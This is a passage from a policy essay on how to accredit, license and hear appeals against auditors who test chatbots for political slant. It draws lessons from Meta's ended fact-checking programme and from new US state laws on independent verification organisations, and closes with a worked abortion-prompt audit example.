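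To detect bias, researchers need to know how often a fact-checker flags accurate posts and misses false ones on each side. They can find out by drawing a random sample of posts, including ones nobody flagged, and establishing which are false. The Community Notes study makes rater bias an unlikely explanation for the gap, but users still choose which posts to write notes about. Auditors of chatbots' values can draw a random sample of answers, but they can't establish which answers are false.

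Fact-checkers had lost the trust of much of the right long before Meta dropped them. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats.

### The end of Meta's US programme

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before President Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would stop using fact-checkers in the United States. Zuckerberg said they had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, criticised fact-checkers' choices about what to check and how, and said that a programme meant to inform people had too often become a tool for censorship. The announcement gave no figures on how often the ratings had been wrong or slanted.

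IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, replied that fact-checkers had added information and had never removed or censored posts. They had followed a code of non-partisanship that Meta required, and Meta had decided what happened to the posts. This is accurate, but the distinction would probably matter little to a publisher that lost 80% of its views because of a rating. Meta was also criticising a penalty that it had designed and could have reduced at any time.

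Meta's US programme ended that April, but by early 2026 the company had not formally ended it anywhere else. IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 signatories in 71 countries, found that Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% a year earlier. The averages for all income sources add up to about 128%, so they show the direction of change more reliably than exact shares. Of the 85 organisations that answered a separate question about Meta's programme, 38% got more than half their revenue from it.

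Of the organisations, 67.2% described themselves as financially vulnerable, 8.8% said they were in financial crisis, and 38.3% had cut full-time staff. Besides Meta, the causes included the US government's closure of its foreign aid agency, which had funded media in many countries, and a drop in the share of revenue from TikTok's fact-checking programme.

Meta replaced the US fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach, which was the penalty publishers resented most. But, as on X, most proposed notes never reach readers. Notes also depend partly on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found that at least one in twenty notes on X cites them. If notes on Facebook follow the pattern on X, Republicans' posts will still get more notes than Democrats' posts.

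Community notes may be easier to accept, though. In an experiment with 1,810 Americans, Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people on both the left and the right trusted these notes, which ordinary users write, more than warnings that called a post misleading without explaining why. The explanation seemed to matter more than who wrote it. Facebook's partners wrote explanations too, so Meta might have gained some of this trust by displaying them more prominently.

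### An accreditor with a few large customers

IFCN's code protected its members from their funders fairly well, but it did nothing to keep the network from depending on one user of its badge. Facebook's needs prompted the vetting process, and Facebook recommended an applicant and funded many of the organisations whose staff sat on the board. According to Legum, Poynter also received money from Facebook, although Mantzarlis said none of it went directly to the network. When Meta changed its mind, the badge lost its most valuable use in the United States, even though IFCN still had the same code and assessors.

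An accreditor for AI auditors would probably have even fewer important users, perhaps four or five developers and some government buyers. Any of them could recommend a friendly auditor, as Facebook did, or threaten to recognise a different accreditor. A government can also pressure a rating's users, as the advertising settlement that deprived NewsGuard of potential customers shows. An accreditor should therefore be able to lose its largest user and still pay its assessors, which it can't do if that user's contracts support most of the organisations it accredits.

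The penalties made the disputes more bitter. Four senators wrote to Zuckerberg after a rating restricted a page run by an organisation with millions of followers. They are unlikely to have written if the rating had only led to a link to an article by some doctors. If a government agency automatically suspended any chatbot that failed an accredited audit, people would fight just as hard over whether a prompt said "fetus" or "unborn child". Some audits need to carry penalties, because an audit with no consequences is easy to ignore. But whoever imposes a penalty should have to justify it separately and answer complaints about it, instead of sending publishers back to the fact-checker as Facebook did.

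The losing side did not accept the result in any of the three cases. Expecting the losers to accept it may be too strict a test, since people who lose in court often still think they were right. A fairer test would be whether people with similar politics but no stake in the case accept the outcome, and in the ThinkProgress dispute some of them did. Nobody seems to have measured this for the other two. The procedures also had flaws, including a waived waiting period, two undisclosed advocacy roles and a renewal that came eleven months late. Critics cited these flaws for years, whether or not they had affected a verdict.

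Even flawless procedures might not have satisfied Live Action, whose main complaint was that nobody had consulted a pro-life obstetrician. IFCN's code covers disclosure, methods and corrections in detail, which are matters of throughput legitimacy, but it contains almost nothing on input legitimacy. The nearest criterion requires fact-checkers to contact whoever made the claim, where possible, to ask for evidence. Science Feedback could have asked two obstetricians with opposing views to review the draft and published their disagreement over what counts as an abortion. The verdict might have been the same, but Live Action's followers would have seen a doctor they trusted take part in reaching it.

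## Licensing AI auditors and hearing appeals

The badge that fact-checkers fought over came from a private network, but in 2026 several US states began creating official badges for AI auditors. Most of these states call a licensed or designated auditor an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state laws are mainly about safety, but they will shape the profession that includes auditors of chatbots' politics, and a legislature could later extend them to cover values.

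### What the new laws require

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of auditors.

| Law or bill | Who licenses the auditor | Who must have an audit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Risks of AI systems, without a list |
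| California AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors | Nobody new, but from 2029 only registered auditors may do this work | Controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | Nobody; companies volunteer | Risks and harms that the state specifies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer hires a competent auditor | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million, yearly from 2028 | Catastrophic risk |
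| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Attorney General | Nobody | Risks that the IVO chooses |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, as introduced in July) | Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Catastrophic risk |

Of the states covered here, only Illinois requires any company to undergo an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. New York passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

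Connecticut's pilot is part of a bill that also covers interior designers, donation bins and funeral contracts (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). Companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. Ohio's bill would create an advisory council inside the Attorney General's office (Maisva, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, 2026). A House committee held hearings on the Ohio bill in March, and the bill will lapse at the end of the year unless it passes.

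One non-profit, Fathom, has promoted this design in several states. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists a Fathom witness in favour. Fathom also welcomed Connecticut's pilot. This isn't improper, but a legislature that wants a licensing system to survive a change in the ruling party should probably hear from people who would have designed it differently.

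Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to do some of the assessing. Congress had passed none of them by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

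### What counts as independent, and whether values count at all

The state laws define independence mostly in terms of money and jobs. Under SB 813, an IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work and from negotiating for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

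The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, would bar a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But its definitions don't cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude Accenture, which is both an evaluator and a large customer of Anthropic.

AB 1405 comes closest to covering ideology. Besides money and jobs, its grounds for disqualification include any "other interest or relationship" likely to compromise an auditor's objectivity. A seat on the board of an abortion-rights or pro-life group might count, but the agency would have to decide case by case.

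None of these laws or bills requires an audit of a chatbot's political or moral slant. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a slanted essay about abortion would not qualify. California's AB 1405 could cover an audit of hiring software for discrimination, since state law forbids such discrimination, but it could cover an audit of a chatbot's political slant only if California first passed a law about that.

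SB 813 and the Ohio bill are more open. Because SB 813 doesn't list the risks an IVO may assess, an applicant could propose to assess political slant, and the agency would have to decide whether slant is a "risk". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft listed "malign persuasion" among the high-impact risks that certifiers had to address. Somebody would have had to decide when persuasion becomes malign, so the legislature may have been wise to leave that out.

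The most useful idea for value audits comes from Illinois, where the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. A developer could also publish what it means by fairness, and an auditor could check whether its chatbot meets that definition. If Anthropic promises equally good essays on both sides of the abortion debate, the auditor can test that promise without deciding whether it is the right one. But a vague promise is easy to keep, so the law would have to require one specific enough for an auditor to show that the developer broke it.

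### Who audits the auditors

Professional standards fill some of the gaps in these laws. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, their access to the system and their openness about what they did. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a specific rule that people must stand aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company under evaluation.

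ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets competence and impartiality requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to control its use of AI. A certifier could meet all these requirements and still approve a company whose chatbot writes slanted essays, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI.

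Both standards could show that an auditor meets a minimum, but some auditors are more independent than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- Who controls the auditor? Self-review gets 0, a separate firm paid by the developer gets 2, and an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3.
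- Does the auditor's AI share components, such as the underlying model, with the AI it is checking? If so, both may miss the same fault.
- Could the developer have altered the evidence without anyone noticing?

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A firm that is paid by the developer and uses another Claude model to score Claude's essays would therefore get a low overall grade, even if its records were impossible to forge.

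This scheme clearly improves on calling an auditor "independent", but it doesn't measure ideology. Ten scorers who all support abortion rights could earn a 3 on every scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance". A value audit would need a fourth scale, perhaps running from a rubric that one camp wrote alone to one that opposing camps wrote and approved together.

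To enforce the standards, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects samples of accounting firms' work and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget and rules.

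The PCAOB's history shows two risks for a body that licenses AI auditors. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had used stolen lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from former board employees who had joined KPMG. The SEC has also replaced the board's chair after each of the last three changes of party in the White House. Such turnover could matter more for AI audits, because accounting rules don't change much from one president to the next, while a new administration could have strong opinions about who is competent to judge a chatbot's answers on abortion.

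Kalkar and colleagues suggest the body overseeing IVOs could be outside government. They point to ABET, a US non-profit that accredits engineering degrees using expert reviewers, published criteria and formal appeals. A private body would be harder for a president to dismiss, but it may depend on a few large users of its badge, as the fact-checking network found.

### Four principles, tested on an abortion audit

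Kalkar and colleagues divide the work among several bodies, according to four principles.

**An auditor reports what it found, and a regulator, court or buyer decides what to do about it.** This suits value audits well because an auditor can report that the left-wing panel gave a chatbot 90 and the right-wing panel gave it 40 without declaring the chatbot biased. But a finding easily becomes a verdict once somebody attaches a pass mark. To prevent that, auditors should state in each report the definition of fairness behind the scores, and any agency that relies on a report should have to give its own reasons for its decision.

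**Separate bodies set and apply the rules.** Lawmakers would decide which uses of AI need an audit, standards bodies would write the criteria, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do the testing. This separation stops an auditor from inventing a rule to reach a result it wants. It works less well when applying the rules takes a lot of judgment. If a scoring plan requires "equally strong" essays, a scorer has to decide whether an argument from the sanctity of life is as strong as one from bodily autonomy, and so partly writes the rule while applying it. Scorers should publish these interpretations so that both camps, rather than lawmakers, can revise the rule for the next edition.

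**A separate body designates IVOs and reviews their work, so auditors do not police themselves.** An arbitration authority settles disputes over access to information, and a "skilled IVO panel" of other auditors re-examines contested findings. In an abortion audit, such a panel can check whether the auditor counted refusals correctly. But auditors who trained together may confirm one another's assumptions about whether an essay was fair, so the panel needs members whom the opposing camps trust.

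**Those who pay do not control.** California and Illinois don't meet this principle, because they let a company choose and pay its own auditor. The pooled fund would meet it. But Kalkar and colleagues would put the fund's administrator inside the body that designates IVOs. Although the administrator would have its own governance, a faction that captured both it and the designating body could withhold work from an auditor and then revoke its licence.

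### An appeal that both camps could use

The laws in force protect auditors more than people who dispute their findings. Before California removes an auditor from its register, it must explain why and give the auditor a chance to contest the decision. Members of the public can report misconduct, but the agency isn't required to investigate. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, and private citizens can't sue under it. Neither state provides a way to appeal an audit's findings.

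The developer should be able to appeal a value audit, as should the groups that wrote the test and any member of the public who can point to a particular prompt, score or undisclosed interest. Disliking the result wouldn't be enough. Staff could combine identical complaints, so that a complaint with 10,000 signatures got the same hearing as a complaint from one person.

| Ground | What the complainant must show | Who decides | Remedy |
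|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A prompt favours one side, or a pair doesn't match | Appeal panel | Rerun the prompt with both wordings |
| Scoring | A score breaks the registered plan, or the auditor miscounted | Appeal panel | New scorers from both camps grade the answers again |
| Conflict of interest | A scorer or the firm hid a relevant tie | The licensing body | Remove the scores, and warn or suspend the auditor |
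| Definition of fairness | The standard itself is wrong | The authors of the next edition | A published reply, with no change to the current result |

Without the last row, complainants would present every objection to the standard as an objection to the wording. People who reject the standard still deserve an answer, but the registered scoring plan should stay fixed until the next edition.

As in commercial arbitration, each camp could nominate one member of the appeal panel, and the chair could come from a list both camps had approved in advance. None of the three should have worked on the audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for re-examinations from a protected reserve that neither the funders nor the original auditor could block. That reserve could also pay for the panel, so that small groups could afford to appeal.

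Appeals should be decided quickly, because leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, by Kalkar and colleagues' count. If an appeal took a year, the audited model would probably have been replaced by the time it was decided. A thirty-day limit seems feasible, because rerunning prompts is quick. The auditor should give the developer a short period to correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and then publish on schedule. If publication had to wait for appeals, a developer could delay every bad result by filing one.

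Any correction should apply to every model in the audit. If the panel is divided, it should publish the majority's reasons and the dissent together, with the score each would produce. Readers could then see how much the disagreement affects the score.

### From complaint to outcome

In a hypothetical case, a licensed auditor tests six chatbots on 40 pairs of abortion prompts. A pair passes only if left-wing and right-wing scorers both find the two essays equally helpful. Chatbot A passes 31 pairs and chatbot B passes 30. A state agency plans to buy one of them and wants a score of at least 70%, or 28 pairs.

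A pro-life doctors' association, which did not help write the test, files three complaints about A's result. Eight pairs use the phrase "abortion care", which the doctors consider loaded. They say that in three other pairs, the essay supporting a ban does not answer the question. They also found that one scorer sits on the board of an abortion-rights group and never disclosed it.

On the first complaint, the panel has the auditor rerun the eight pairs with the word "abortion" instead. With six chatbots, two prompts per pair and five runs of each prompt, that takes 480 new answers. The scoring plan already requires a pair to pass under both versions of any disputed term. Seven of A's eight pairs get the same result. In the eighth, A now adds a warning to one essay and not the other, so the pair fails and A's score drops to 30.

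New scorers from both camps then read the three disputed pairs without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Both camps reject two of the pairs, which lowers A's score to 28. In the third pair, the essay supporting the ban argues mainly that abortion endangers women's health and barely mentions the moral status of the fetus. Two panel members decide that the essay did what the prompt asked. The third member dissents, writing that few opponents of abortion would recognise it as their own case. The auditor checks the other chatbots' essays for the same faults and finds one in B's, which lowers B's score to 29.

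The licensing body upholds the complaint about the scorer. The auditor removes that person's scores for all six chatbots, which changes no other result. The firm's entry on the public register now includes a warning.

The auditor publishes A's original score of 78%, the corrected 70% and the dissenter's 68%. The agency's threshold falls between the last two. B, which had been behind A, is now ahead. But if the 40 pairs are a random sample of possible abortion prompts, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the agency can't conclude much from the change in order or the gap between majority and dissent. It would do better to read some of the essays, test more pairs and explain its choice. The doctors corrected real mistakes, though they didn't win every point, and anyone who thinks the panel got the third pair wrong can read the dissent.

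### Does a licence endorse one view of fairness?

The most serious objection to licensing is that it would lend the state's authority to one idea of fairness. Officials would decide who was competent to judge chatbots, and they would naturally choose people whose methods seemed sensible to them. Developers would advertise that they had passed a state-licensed audit. Courts might rely on the audit too, since SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant, though not conclusive, when someone sues over harm from an AI system. Auditors with a different definition of fairness could lose clients without anyone showing that they were wrong.

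Compulsory licensing would be worse. If California ever required chatbots to be politically neutral, AB 1405 would stop unregistered auditors from auditing the controls that developers used to comply. That might exclude some of the state's best critics. Licensing would also raise a free-speech problem, since a report on a chatbot's politics is political speech. In a 2018 case brought by pro-life pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection.

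A licence can cover procedure alone. The state could require auditors to register their scoring plans, disclose their funders and conflicts, keep records, publish every completed audit and submit to appeals. It would not judge auditors on whether they preferred equal essays, equal distance from the parties or plain accuracy. Two auditors with opposite definitions could both hold a licence, just as two newspapers with opposite politics can belong to the same press council. Both California laws already move in this direction. SB 813 disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system, and AB 1405 disclaims any endorsement of a registered auditor.

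But procedural rules can also hide an official's preferences. Under SB 813, the agency must consider suspending an IVO for conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity, objectivity or competence. An official who disliked an auditor's conclusions about abortion could try to use that phrase against it. A licence for value audits should therefore list the specific breaches that can end it, such as hiding a funder or suppressing a result, and let the auditor challenge the decision in court.

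Requiring opposing camps to take part also involves a judgement about substance, because somebody has to decide which camps count. The state could avoid that choice by requiring auditors only to disclose who wrote and scored the test. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each designation to a defined category of work, and a value auditor's licence could do the same, for instance by covering "paired-prompt tests of even-handedness" rather than "fairness". With those limits, and as long as no law requires a chatbot to pass, the state can convincingly argue that it is licensing auditors without choosing a definition of fairness. That argument fails if the state makes one licensed test a condition of selling a chatbot, because it has then chosen a definition, whatever the licence covers.
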